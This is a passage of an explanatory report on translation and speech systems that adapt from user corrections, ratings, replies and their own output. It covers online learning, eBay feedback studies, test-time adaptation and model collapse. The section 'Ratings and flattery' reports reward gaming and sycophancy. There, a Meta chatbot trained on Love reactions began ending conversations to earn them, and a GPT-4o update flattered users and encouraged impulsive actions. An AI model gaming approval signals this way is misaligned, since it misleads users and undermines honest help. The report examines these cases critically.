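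They compared four optimisers, which are rules for turning a gradient into a change in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the rule given above, with the same learning rate for every weight. Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam adjust the step for each weight according to its past gradients. For each optimiser, they tested an aggressive learning rate, which gave the best BLEU score after a single update, and a conservative one, which gave the best score after 100,000 updates.

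They measured the results on three kinds of text: the stream of simulated user corrections, other text from the same domain, and general text from outside it. They used the second kind to check whether the model had learned something useful about the domain or only fitted the sentences it trained on, and the third to check how much worse it had become at translating general text. For comparison, they also trained models in batches on all the corrections collected so far.

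No setting worked best throughout. Quality tended to decline as updates accumulated, particularly with high learning rates. Adam was the least stable. Its scores dropped sharply after 100 updates at its aggressive rate and after 10,000 at its conservative one. Adagrad usually started slowly but did well later. SGD and RMSProp with a learning rate of 0.05 were the best compromise, because quality improved early and declined fairly little. But the best rates differed between TED talks and news, and a developer has to choose a rate before knowing what a customer will translate.

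After 100,000 corrections, batch training was generally the better choice. On TED talks, it beat every online method on both the corrections and other talks. On news, with the conservative rates, three of the four online methods clearly beat batch training on the corrections, but batch training was slightly better on other news text. A developer who looked only at the user's corrections would therefore have overestimated the online models. Batch training also did better on general text in all but one comparison.

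Etchegoyhen and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods. A system would learn online for a limited number of sentences, so that the translator benefits immediately. At intervals, the developer would return to an earlier copy of the model and train it in batches on all the corrections collected since. This would remove the side effects of the online updates but keep the corrections. Each batch step also averages over many sentences, so the peculiarities of any one sentence have less influence. The suggestion is sensible given the results, but the researchers did not test it.

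The simulation may also exaggerate how quickly models deteriorate. It used existing human translations as corrections, which usually differ more from the machine's output than real post-edits do. In the 2019 study by Domingo and colleagues, the static engine's TER on one document was 54.0 against existing translations but 39.5 against post-edits. Real corrections would probably involve smaller changes, so a model might remain stable for longer.

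### From small networks to language models

All of these experiments used networks that are small by today's standards. The Heidelberg and medical-equipment studies used recurrent networks, an older design that transformers have largely replaced. A language model can learn from a post-edit by the same rule, so the conflict between fast learning and stability should remain. The size of the benefits is much less certain, because the medical-equipment engine was not trained on documents of that kind, and a modern language model would probably make fewer mistakes for translators to correct.

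Recent research suggests that corrections can harm a language model in ways that standard scores miss. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models on source sentences paired with translations weakened several of the strengths such models have over older translation systems. The damage grew with the amount of training data, even as general translation quality kept improving. Adding text in a single language to the training data helped preserve these strengths. The study did not test updates after single sentences, but it gives reason to doubt that a rising BLEU score means an adapted language model is improving in every respect.

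The ordinary update uses only the post-edit, but other researchers also train the model on the translation that the person rejected. *Data-Efficient Domain Adaptation for LLM-based MT using Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training a language model on pairs of translations, with the model's own raw translation marked as rejected and an approved translation marked as chosen. The approved translations came from a translation memory, so this too was a simulation of post-editing.

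Adapters make updates cheaper. The common method LoRA leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, X and Y:

W′ = W + XYᵀ

If W has p rows and q columns, and X and Y have r columns each, training changes r(p + q) numbers instead of p × q. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 with r = 8, that is 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Carrión and Casacuberta found that LoRA adapted dedicated translation models about as well as training all the weights (*Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, 2025). They also added a penalty for changing values that had mattered in earlier training. The penalty reduced forgetting, but they acknowledge that it may slightly weaken learning of new material.

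In *Adaptive CAT-embedded MT for low-memory, low-compute end-user devices*, Sabo (2026) considers it impractical to update a model's weights after each segment on the average translator's hardware. Sabo's system, built for the Swiss company STAR, instead detects changed terms in a post-edit and adds them to a glossary. In *TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) present a post-editing tool that collects corrections, but they leave continuous fine-tuning for future work, partly because suitable data are hard to gather.

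None of these recent studies had translators correct the output of a language model that updated after every sentence. The user trials from 2017 to 2020 therefore show that the method can work, but not how much it would help or harm a translator using a current model.

### Services that still change weights

The clearest commercial example is LILT, which says it updates its models after every sentence. Mai's *Introducing LILT Contextual AI* says these updates change adapter layers. That article is undated, but LILT's *The Power of Proprietary Models* (2026) still says its models learn from human feedback in real time rather than being trained in "one-time bursts".

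LILT confusingly calls this process "in-context learning", a term that usually means placing examples in a language model's prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. A customer who saw only the "in-context learning" switch in LILT's settings could easily conclude that the model stays fixed. Watching the suggestions would not show whether the model changes either, because some suggestions don't come from it. According to LILT's *Instant Translate*, the editor shows a stored translation whenever one matches the new sentence by more than 75%, and uses the adaptive model only otherwise.

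LILT's help pages also describe behaviour that resembles the learning-rate problem. The model may pick up a new term in the next segment or take longer, and LILT warns, without explaining why, that it may return to its original suggestions later in a document. LILT's *Managing Data Sources* adds that suggestions can get worse over time if a customer uploads poor translations. Customers can switch adaptation off or reset the model, which retrains it on all the confirmed segments. A reset is close to the periodic batch training that Etchegoyhen and colleagues recommend, except that a person has to notice the problem and request the reset.

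For each request, ModernMT retrieves similar sentences from the user's translation memory and briefly fine-tunes the network on them. *The ModernMT Project* (Bertoldi, Caroselli and Federico, 2018) reports that this takes a fraction of a second. The system discards the weight changes after each job, so a large update cannot damage later translations, which avoids much of the learning-rate dilemma. A bad sentence pair in the memory can still cause the same error whenever the system retrieves it.

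Systems that learn from each corrected sentence remain competitive with language models. Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026), in *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, translated messages for asylum seekers from English into 14 languages, with a translation memory of only 358 sentences. ModernMT did best overall, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with similar past translations in its prompt, beat it on six of the languages. The two systems have different base models, so the comparison does not show whether changing a model's weights works better than putting examples in its prompt. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025) warns that even one bad example in a prompt can make a translation worse.

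Translated's newer system, Lara, adapts to a user's stored translations without training, but a customer's text can still influence its weights. According to Lara Translate's *How Learning Mode, Incognito Mode, and customer assets affect model training* (2026), the standard "Learning Mode" allows the company to keep source texts and translations and later train its models on them.

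## What users rate, click and overlook

A post-edit contains the translation the translator wanted. Most people who dictate or translate never provide anything so informative. They leave a star rating, click on a result, complain in their next message or carry on. These signals take users almost no effort, so a large service can collect many of them, but they are easy to misread.

### Learning from a single output

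A user who rates a translation has usually seen only one, so the rating gives the system no information about the other translations it could have produced. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after one-armed bandits, or slot machines, because a gambler who plays one machine doesn't find out what the others would have paid.

To learn from a rating, a training program can convert it into a number r, the reward, and compare it with r̄, the average of past rewards. In its simplest form, the update is:

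w ← w + η(r − r̄)∇log p(y | x, w)

This is the same step as for a post-edit, except that the translation y is the system's own output instead of a correction, and the factor (r − r̄) scales the step. An above-average rating makes y more probable as a translation of x, and a below-average rating makes it less probable.

Low ratings are particularly hard to use. If a 12-word translation has one wrong noun and gets two stars, the update lowers the probability of the whole sentence, because the rating doesn't identify the noun as the error. Since probabilities add up to one, the other translations together become more probable, but the rating doesn't show which of them is better. If a service always shows the translation that its model ranks highest, it also never records how users respond to the alternatives.

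### Stars and searches on eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of learning with feedback from real users. Visitors to eBay's Spanish site could move the mouse over a product's translated title to see the English original, then rate the translation from one to five stars. The data included about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and 58% of the titles averaged five stars.

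The researchers first checked whether the ratings reflected translation quality. Three bilingual experts rated a balanced sample of 1,000 titles, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). But the experts barely agreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so the lack of correlation doesn't prove that the users were wrong. Stars may just be a poor way to judge product titles, most of which are strings of keywords.

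Three other annotators had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. Their kappa was 0.45, and by majority vote they agreed with 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. The sample was balanced, but user ratings are mostly high, so the annotators would probably have agreed with a larger share of all ratings.

Users gave the translation of one product title, for bean seeds, an average of one star, while experts gave it 4.66. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and separated "King" from "Purple" in the variety name "Purple King", so the users' low rating had some justification. Kreutzer and colleagues note that in other cases a low rating may reflect annoyance with the product, the picture or the purchase.

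The researchers then trained a translation model that had never seen product titles. The table shows the main results.

| What the model learned from | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.4 | 57.6 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 | 57.8 |
| The same ratings, shuffled at random | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| Translations with five stars, treated as correct | 34.4 | 48.0 |
| A random selection of the same size, treated as correct | 34.2 | 48.1 |
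| Translations from search results, treated as correct | 34.4 | 47.9 |
| The same, with extra reward for words in the search query | 34.5 | 46.9 |

The real ratings worked no better than shuffled ones. A more elaborate method used a second model to predict ratings for translations that nobody had rated. The predicted ratings rose, but TER worsened to 64.3 because the second model overrated translations with major faults. Treating five-star translations as correct improved the output, but treating a random selection of translations as correct worked about as well, so the improvement came from training on product titles rather than from the ratings.

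Searches provided better information. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked a title, eBay stored it with the query. After filtering out unreliable cases, the researchers had 164,065 examples. In one, a shopper had searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the translated title used "cerradura", another word for lock. The title contained one of the two query words, so it scored 0.5.

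Training with rewards for matching words raised the average share of query words in the translated titles from 46% to 68%. Most of this rise again came from exposure to product titles, since training on the clicked titles without the queries reached 63%. Using the queries added about five points and brought a small but significant improvement in BLEU and TER.

The queries helped because they contained words that the shopper would have used, whereas a click alone shows only that somebody was interested in the product. With the query, the training program could reward individual words and score translations that eBay had never displayed, which star ratings do not allow. This reward alone would have taught the model to write nothing but query words, so the researchers combined it with ordinary training on the stored translations.

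### Ratings and flattery

Later evidence from chatbots suggests that ratings from enough users can be a consistent signal, though not necessarily of accuracy. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, but a model trained on a million examples predicted them well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta observed in the reaction rate.

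In a live test, the chatbot version trained hardest for Love reactions received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became more cheerful, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users often give a Love reaction to a friendly goodbye, and the chatbot had begun to end conversations unnecessarily. The model that predicted the reactions also penalised some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. A version trained with less weight on Love reactions received 9.7% more of them, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

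In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. User ratings are only a suspected cause, because OpenAI calls this an early assessment and the update also changed the model's use of memory and fresh data. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

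OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same signal, and a test based on users' ratings is unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

### Learning from replies

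A reply can be much more informative than a rating. If someone using a language model to translate writes "No, I meant a river bank", the message identifies the error and supplies the right meaning. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi found that more than half of users' messages in the later parts of long conversations contained feedback. Praise was rare, and some of it followed harmful answers. Training on the content of negative feedback improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

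Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model's own reading of the reply. For each token yᵢ in the original answer, the training program compares two probabilities. One depends on the conversation x and the earlier tokens y₍<ᵢ₎, and the other also takes the user's reply o into account:

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

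If the user's reply makes a token less probable, Aᵢ is negative, and training makes that token less likely in similar conversations. For example, suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO, but the model answers "YES, water is wet". The user repeats the instruction, which makes the extra words less probable. If the probability of one of them fell from 0.6 to 0.2, its Aᵢ would be log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. The program can therefore penalize individual words in an answer, which a star rating does not allow.

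The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 real conversations that others had selected for signs of feedback. Its win rate on a standard chat benchmark rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on randomly chosen conversations gave smaller gains and slightly reduced its score on hard maths and coding questions. User replies unrelated to the previous answer produced almost no learning signal.

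The same method can adapt a model to one person. In one test, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. But another language model simulated the user, and real people may express preferences less clearly. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method does not distinguish honest from malicious feedback.

Automatic evaluation may have understated the value of user feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise faulty answers with and without feedback. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Yet in cases where only the large model's revision with feedback solved the problem, an automatic judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time.

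The figures for real conversations are uncertain, because people often disagreed with the automatic decisions about which problems the models had resolved (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher in a second test, where the researchers had planted the errors (kappa 0.81). Neither test involved retraining. In the second, feedback helped again, raising the success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one.

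Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model decide which real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, other people's recipes should stay as they are. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each user's reply into parts to handle this. One adapter learns corrections that any good answer would need, and another learns preferences that apply only in some situations. Unrelated requests train neither. In translation, a complaint about a wrong verb tense would go to the first adapter, and a request for informal wording would go to the second. The base model sorts the parts, so it could still misread a reply and sort it incorrectly.

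Dictation software first has to work out whether the user is responding to the transcript or dictating new text. Someone who says "No, Megan, not Morgan" may see those words appear in the document. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, use a language model to classify each utterance as a confirmation, new text or a correction, and then edit the transcript if necessary. If the software mistook a correction for new text, the original error would stay in place, as if the user had accepted it.

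### Errors that nobody corrects

Suppose a user dictates 1,000 words, the recogniser gets 100 of them wrong and the user corrects 60. If the software treats all unedited text as correct, it stores 40 errors as right answers. More generally, for N words, an error rate e and a share c of errors that the user corrects:

stored errors = N × e × (1 − c) = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 40

If a recogniser gets 100 of 1,000 words wrong and the user corrects 60, 4% of the words stored for training are still wrong. Training on these errors makes the recogniser more likely to repeat them. For example, if it misspells a surname ten times and the user fixes six, the other four still reinforce the wrong spelling. Estimating the error rate from the user's corrections also gives 6% instead of the true 10%.

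Discarding all unedited text would leave the software with only the 60 corrected words to learn from. Such narrow training could make it worse at ordinary speech, as in Google's simulations. One compromise would be to keep unedited text only where something suggests the user read it, such as a correction in the same sentence.

The 40% in this example is an assumption, and professional reviewers miss far less. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) examined 217 clinical notes from two healthcare organisations. The recogniser's output had 74 errors per 1,000 words. The notes had four per 1,000 after a professional transcriptionist edited them and three after a physician reviewed and signed them.

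The physicians therefore signed notes that still contained most of the errors the transcriptionists had left. Of the errors in the signed notes, 25.9% involved clinical information and 6.4% were clinically significant. The study does not show how many errors physicians would miss without a transcriptionist, and someone dictating a quick message probably checks less carefully than a physician or a transcriptionist.

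Missing words are especially easy to overlook. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, points out that readers have to notice what is absent rather than correct what is on the page. Checking also takes time, and in one simulation clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

### Readers who cannot check a translation

Many people who use machine translation can't read the output, so when they don't report errors, that is even weaker evidence that the output is correct than it is for people who dictate in their own language. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators. It also cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, a third of whom had used machine translation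 at work, mostly in health and social care.

Such users tend to judge a translation by how well it reads. The research that Carpuat and colleagues review suggests that awkward language reduces trust more than errors of meaning do, although errors of meaning can be more misleading. A system trained on these users' ratings could therefore learn to write smoothly without becoming more accurate. People can also rate the same translation differently when its label is changed from "machine" to "human".

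People often check a translation by having a machine translate it back into the original language. In one experiment in the review, back-translation increased users' confidence in the text they produced but did not improve its quality. Adding back-translation could therefore cause an adaptive system to store more errors if it counts confident acceptance as approval.

### Asking about doubtful passages

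A system can ask users about a likely error instead of interpreting their silence. The question draws their attention to the possible mistake, so their answer should be more reliable than unedited text. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) added small error detectors to a fixed speech recogniser. If noise seems to have caused an error, the system asks the speaker to repeat the words or find a quieter place. If the sound was clear but the word was probably new to the recogniser, the system may ask for its spelling.

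Asking simulated users up to three rounds of questions reduced the word error rate (WER) by as much as 31%. On clear speech from unfamiliar subjects or accents, the detectors found 58% of the wrong words, compared with 24% for a method based on the recogniser's confidence. The system would not ask about the other 42%. A language model wrote the users' replies, and in the main experiments a synthetic voice read them clearly, whatever the original speaker's accent.

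Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, describe a system that interrupts people while they are speaking. It quotes the words on either side of a doubtful passage and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. The researchers measured the burden on speakers as:

burden = interruptions per minute + 0.05 × repeated words per minute

On recordings of meetings, asking for words to be repeated removed 23% of the word errors when a synthetic voice gave the replies. It removed 16% when the replies came from the speakers' own close-up microphones, which would reduce the word error rate (WER) from 30% to about 25%. Both results were at a burden of about 6, which could mean five interruptions and 20 repeated words per minute. Few people in a meeting would tolerate an interruption every 12 seconds. A language model that corrected the transcript without interrupting anyone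 removed 6% of the errors.

Parashar and colleagues warn that the system may interrupt people more often if their accents are rare in the training data, though they did not measure this. They also note that the language model inserting the repeated words may add something the speaker never said. Both clarification systems leave the recogniser's weights unchanged, so neither study tested whether the answers make good training data.

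### Users who adapt to the system

People also change how they speak to suit the machine. Carpuat and colleagues review research which found that people repeat themselves and use a less varied vocabulary when they converse through machine translation. These habits can prevent errors, but they also make communication less natural.

Users may have to adjust even more to voice commands. In *VoiceAlign*, Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah (2026) studied how people correct text by voice. The four commercial systems they analysed require exact wording and may discard a command if the speaker pauses for more than a second or two. The 16 participants in their first study found the commands restrictive and similar to programming. This is another reason users might leave errors uncorrected.

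VoiceAlign uses a language model to turn a loosely worded command into the exact form the existing software needs. In a test with 12 people, it halved failed commands and reduced the number of commands per task by 25%.

A recogniser that retrains on its user's speech could run into problems if the user is also adapting to it. If someone learns to pronounce names with exaggerated care, the stored recordings will contain that careful speech, and a model trained on them may do worse when the person speaks normally. A developer could not tell from a falling error rate alone whether the model or the user had changed. VoiceAlign's trials could not test this because the underlying software stayed the same. A developer could check by running the new recordings through the original base model. If its error rate has also fallen, at least part of the improvement comes from the recordings rather than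 the retraining.

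## Learning from the system's own output

A recogniser can also adapt without corrections, ratings or replies. It transcribes the user's speech, and a training program adjusts its weights using the transcript or the probabilities used to produce it. This is test-time adaptation, which changes a model during use from unlabelled input alone. It suits users who never correct anything, and it can adjust to a noisy street within seconds. But the process doesn't compare the output with what the person said, so training can reinforce mistakes as well as correct guesses.

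### Pseudo-labels and entropy

The standard method treats the model's own transcript, called a pseudo-label, as the correct answer and fine-tunes the model on it as usual. If the recogniser has written "win" for "Nguyen", it therefore learns to write "win" more often.

Entropy minimisation makes the model more certain without first choosing an answer. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options:

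H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely.

Suppose there are only two candidate words, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), are positive when the model favours the first word. The slope of the entropy is −z with respect to p, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives −z × p(1 − p), so a gradient step that lowers the entropy is:

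z ← z + η × z × p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, a positive z rises and a negative z falls. The more probable word therefore becomes even more probable, whether or not it is correct, because the formula doesn't include the correct word. Suppose a user says "fifty" and the model gives "fifteen" a probability of 60%. With η = 1, the probability of "fifteen" rises as follows.

| Steps taken | Log-odds z | Probability of the wrong word |
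|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 5 | 1.12 | 75% |
| 10 | 2.20 | 90% |

In this example the most probable word never changes, so the steps could not have corrected the transcript. Entropy minimisation can reduce errors only because different words depend on the same weights. If the recogniser gets most of a noisy recording right, adjusting the weights to fit those words may also help it handle the noise and correct a word it was unsure of. If most of its guesses are wrong, the adjustments can spread those errors to other words.

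When the model is undecided, a pseudo-label changes z more than entropy minimisation does. For the chosen word, a pseudo-label raises z by η(1 − p), while entropy minimisation raises it by η × z × p(1 − p). At p = 51% and η = 1, the increases are 0.49 and 0.01 respectively.

This caution helped in a test by Samsung researchers van Dalen, Zhang and colleagues (2025). In *Robust Unsupervised Adaptation of a Speech Recogniser Using Entropy Minimisation*, they adapted a recogniser separately to each of 100 speakers, using recordings with added background noise and simulated room echo. Their program took the five most probable transcripts of each utterance and reduced the entropy among them. It rescaled the five probabilities to add up to one, because otherwise it could have lowered its error measure by moving probability to transcripts outside the list.

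A change in how the researchers trained the base model lowered the average word error rate (WER) from 24.4% to 22.2%. Adapting the model to each speaker with one minute of unlabelled speech lowered it further, to 19.4%. Entropy minimisation did better than pseudo-labels whichever weights the researchers adapted, and it helped the vast majority of speakers.

### Adapting to one utterance

The simplest protection against accumulated errors is to discard every update after using it. *Listen, Adapt, Better WER* (Lin, Li and Lee, 2022) describes one such method, SUTA (Single-Utterance Test-time Adaptation). The recogniser assigns probabilities to the possible characters in each short slice of sound, or frame. SUTA ignores frames where the most probable output is a blank, then calculates a loss from the entropy of the remaining probabilities and from how much different characters share probability.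 To reduce this loss, it adjusts the normalisation layers and the part of the network that extracts features from the sound. After ten steps, the adapted model transcribes the utterance, and SUTA restores the original weights. On a desktop graphics card, this took about 0.115 seconds per second of speech.

A confident frame contributes little to ordinary entropy minimisation, although it is more likely to be right. SUTA therefore divides the model's scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. In the two-word example, a frame at 99% normally produces a step about half as large as a frame at 60%. After the division, its step is about five times as large as the other frame's. The division made a large difference on CHiME-3, a set of noisy recordings. The unadapted recogniser had a WER of 31.2%, which SUTA lowered to 29.9% without the division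 and 25.0% with it.

The recogniser had trained on audiobooks, but SUTA still reduced its WER on other audiobook recordings from 8.6% to 7.3%. On volunteers' recordings of Wikipedia sentences, WER fell from 36.8% to 31.2%. A version with pseudo-labels lowered WER only to 30.4% on CHiME-3, and it made recognition drastically worse when it could change more than the normalisation layers. Lin and colleagues found that SUTA helped less with utterances shorter than two seconds but did not make their recognition worse.

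The best number of steps varies between utterances. *SUTA-LM* (2025) describes a version of SUTA that chooses this number automatically and uses a separate language model to rescore the candidate transcripts. Its average WER over 18 datasets was 19.9%, compared with 21.3% for SUTA.

Whisper needs a different calculation because it generates each token from the earlier ones, so changing its weights also changes which transcripts it is likely to produce. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier methods left out part of the gradient. Using the full gradient improved Whisper's accuracy in more than 20 settings, including noise, accents and several languages. The method resets the model after each utterance, so a bad update cannot affect the next one, but the system learns nothing lasting about its user.

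### Keeping some of what the system learns

DSUTA (Dynamic SUTA), described in *Continual Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech* (Lin, Huang and Lee, 2024), is designed to keep useful changes without keeping all the errors. It maintains a set of slowly changing weights. For each utterance, it copies these weights, adapts the copy with SUTA, transcribes the speech and discards the copy. After every five utterances, it updates the slow weights once, using the average loss over those five. A strange recording can therefore spoil its own transcript but has limited influence on later ones.

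DSUTA also returns the slow weights to the base model when the sound seems to have changed. After a reset, it saves a copy of the slow weights at the 50th utterance. For each of the next 50 utterances, it calculates the saved copy's loss minus the base model's loss, which gives a difference D. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these differences. From then on, it averages D over each group of five utterances and checks whether:

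(average D − μ) / (σ/√5) > 2

A value above 2 means that the saved weights fit the new audio unusually badly compared with the base model. DSUTA treats this as a shift, though an extra "patience" setting makes the resets more stable. The rule doesn't use correct transcripts, so it detects changes in the model's certainty rather than errors.

The researchers tested DSUTA on audiobook recordings with added noise, such as air conditioners, vacuum cleaners and background chatter. The easy and hard streams each had 2,500 utterances and five kinds of noise. The long stream had 10,000 utterances, and the noise changed at random every 20 to 500 utterances.

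| Method | WER, easy | WER, hard | WER, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.7% | 74.6% | 61.0% |
| SUTA, reset after every utterance | 24.0% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| SUTA, never reset | 37.3% | 83.6% | 100.3% |
| DSUTA, never reset | 24.0% | 45.6% | 43.2% |
| DSUTA, reset every 50 utterances | 22.8% | 49.4% | 45.2% |
| DSUTA, reset at detected shifts | 22.7% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| DSUTA, reset at the true changes of noise | 21.7% | 36.9% | 39.5% |

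Without resets, SUTA made about as many errors on the long stream as there were words, even though this version took only one adaptation step per utterance. Taking more steps caused severe collapse. Someone who dictates 100 utterances a day would reach 10,000 utterances in just over three months.

The shift detector was useful but unreliable. In one run on the hard stream, the noise changed after 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 utterances. DSUTA reset after 155, 555, 790 and 1,045, so it reset twice without a change and missed the last two changes. On the long stream, its resets still worked better than resetting exactly when the noise changed. Lin and colleagues suggest that learning from one kind of noise sometimes helps with another, which would make some resets wasteful. With a different recogniser, HuBERT-large, DSUTA did slightly better on the long stream without resets (17.8%) than with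 them (19.0%).

DSUTA's advantage was greatest when the base model did badly. With quieter air-conditioner noise, SUTA had a WER of 10.6% and DSUTA 11.5%, so a person dictating in a quiet room might gain nothing from the slow weights. In the noisy CHiME-3 recordings, SUTA had a WER of 23.3% and DSUTA 21.7%. The experiments varied the noise but did not test changes in speaker, accent or speaking style. In a personal model, a reset triggered by a noisy train could also erase useful adaptation to the owner's voice.

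### How long before a model collapses?

Harmful self-training can end in collapse, where the model gives the same few outputs whatever the input. The training loss may not reveal this. If the loss is entropy, a recogniser that wrote "the" for every sound with complete certainty would score zero, the best possible value.

Most research on collapse uses image classifiers. A common safeguard is to have two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The student trains on the teacher's outputs, and the teacher's weights follow a slow average of the student's:

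teacher ← β × teacher + (1 − β) × student

With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights make up a fraction βⁿ of the teacher after n updates, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) argues that this averaging only postpones collapse, because the student's errors gradually enter the teacher and then return to the student as training targets.

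Their experiments support this. On one standard sequence of corrupted images, a simple method with an averaged teacher was 27.3% accurate, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. When they repeated the sequence 20 times, the method's average accuracy fell to 7.9%. With a frozen teacher, which never changes, the method was 28.8% accurate on the single sequence and 31.3% over the 20 repetitions. They then tested both kinds of teacher with four published methods on five long benchmarks, using two batch sizes, for a total of 40 cases per kind. Accuracy was at least one percentage point below the unadapted model's in 21 cases with averaged teachers and in three with frozen teachers.

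Freezing the teacher can also prevent useful learning. It reduced the accuracy of the CoTTA method from 52.8% to 35.4% on a long image test where the averaged teacher had worked well. In another CoTTA test, an even slower average (β = 0.9999) beat a frozen teacher with 20 repetitions but did much worse with 100, so a developer who stopped at 20 would have chosen the less stable design.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found no collapse over 256 batches of corrupted images. The accuracy of one method, TENT, which minimises entropy without a teacher, rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on images with one kind of noise after 160 intervening batches with other corruptions.

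This result does not rule out eventual collapse. Sójka and colleagues tested TENT on the same benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, for about 47,000 batches. Its average accuracy was 20.1%, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted model. Differences between the studies, such as batch size, may have contributed to the contrasting results, but a test of 256 batches is weak evidence about a run more than 180 times as long. Guha Majumdar and Saha acknowledge that they did not test longer streams. They also found that adaptation made accuracy slightly worse in 6 or 7 of 75 conditions, mostly where the unadapted model already did well.

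Dictation software usually receives one utterance at a time, which may increase the risk of learning from its own output. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026), without averaging over a batch, overfitting to single inputs can build up over thousands of steps until the model collapses. In the paper's experiments, which also use images, two existing methods that include resets still collapsed occasionally.

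A reset can remove accumulated errors, but it can also remove useful learning. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore reset only part of the network, and only when the model's predictions become unusually concentrated. They combine the predictions for a batch into one set of probabilities, q₁, q₂ and so on, and calculate:

C = q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …

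C is high when the model gives similar answers to every input in the batch, which entropy calculated separately for each input does not reveal. If C rises above its running average, the program restores layers to their original weights, starting nearest the output. The further C is above the average, the more layers the program restores.

On the hardest image benchmark, one adaptation method was 12.5% accurate without this scheme, 15.4% with full resets at fixed intervals and 22.2% with the selective resets. On the easiest, fixed resets made almost no difference and selective resets raised accuracy from 49.9% to 51.4%. A speech recogniser would need its own version of C, because a doctor who dictates similar notes all morning also produces repetitive text. The running average may allow for this, as it did in image tests with uneven mixes of classes.

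Evidence from speech is more limited. In the DSUTA experiments, continual entropy minimisation ruined a recogniser within 10,000 utterances. The experiments also included AWMC, which trains on pseudo-labels and uses an extra "anchor" model to prevent collapse. AWMC did not collapse on the long stream, but its WER of 60.6% was barely better than the 61.0% without adaptation.

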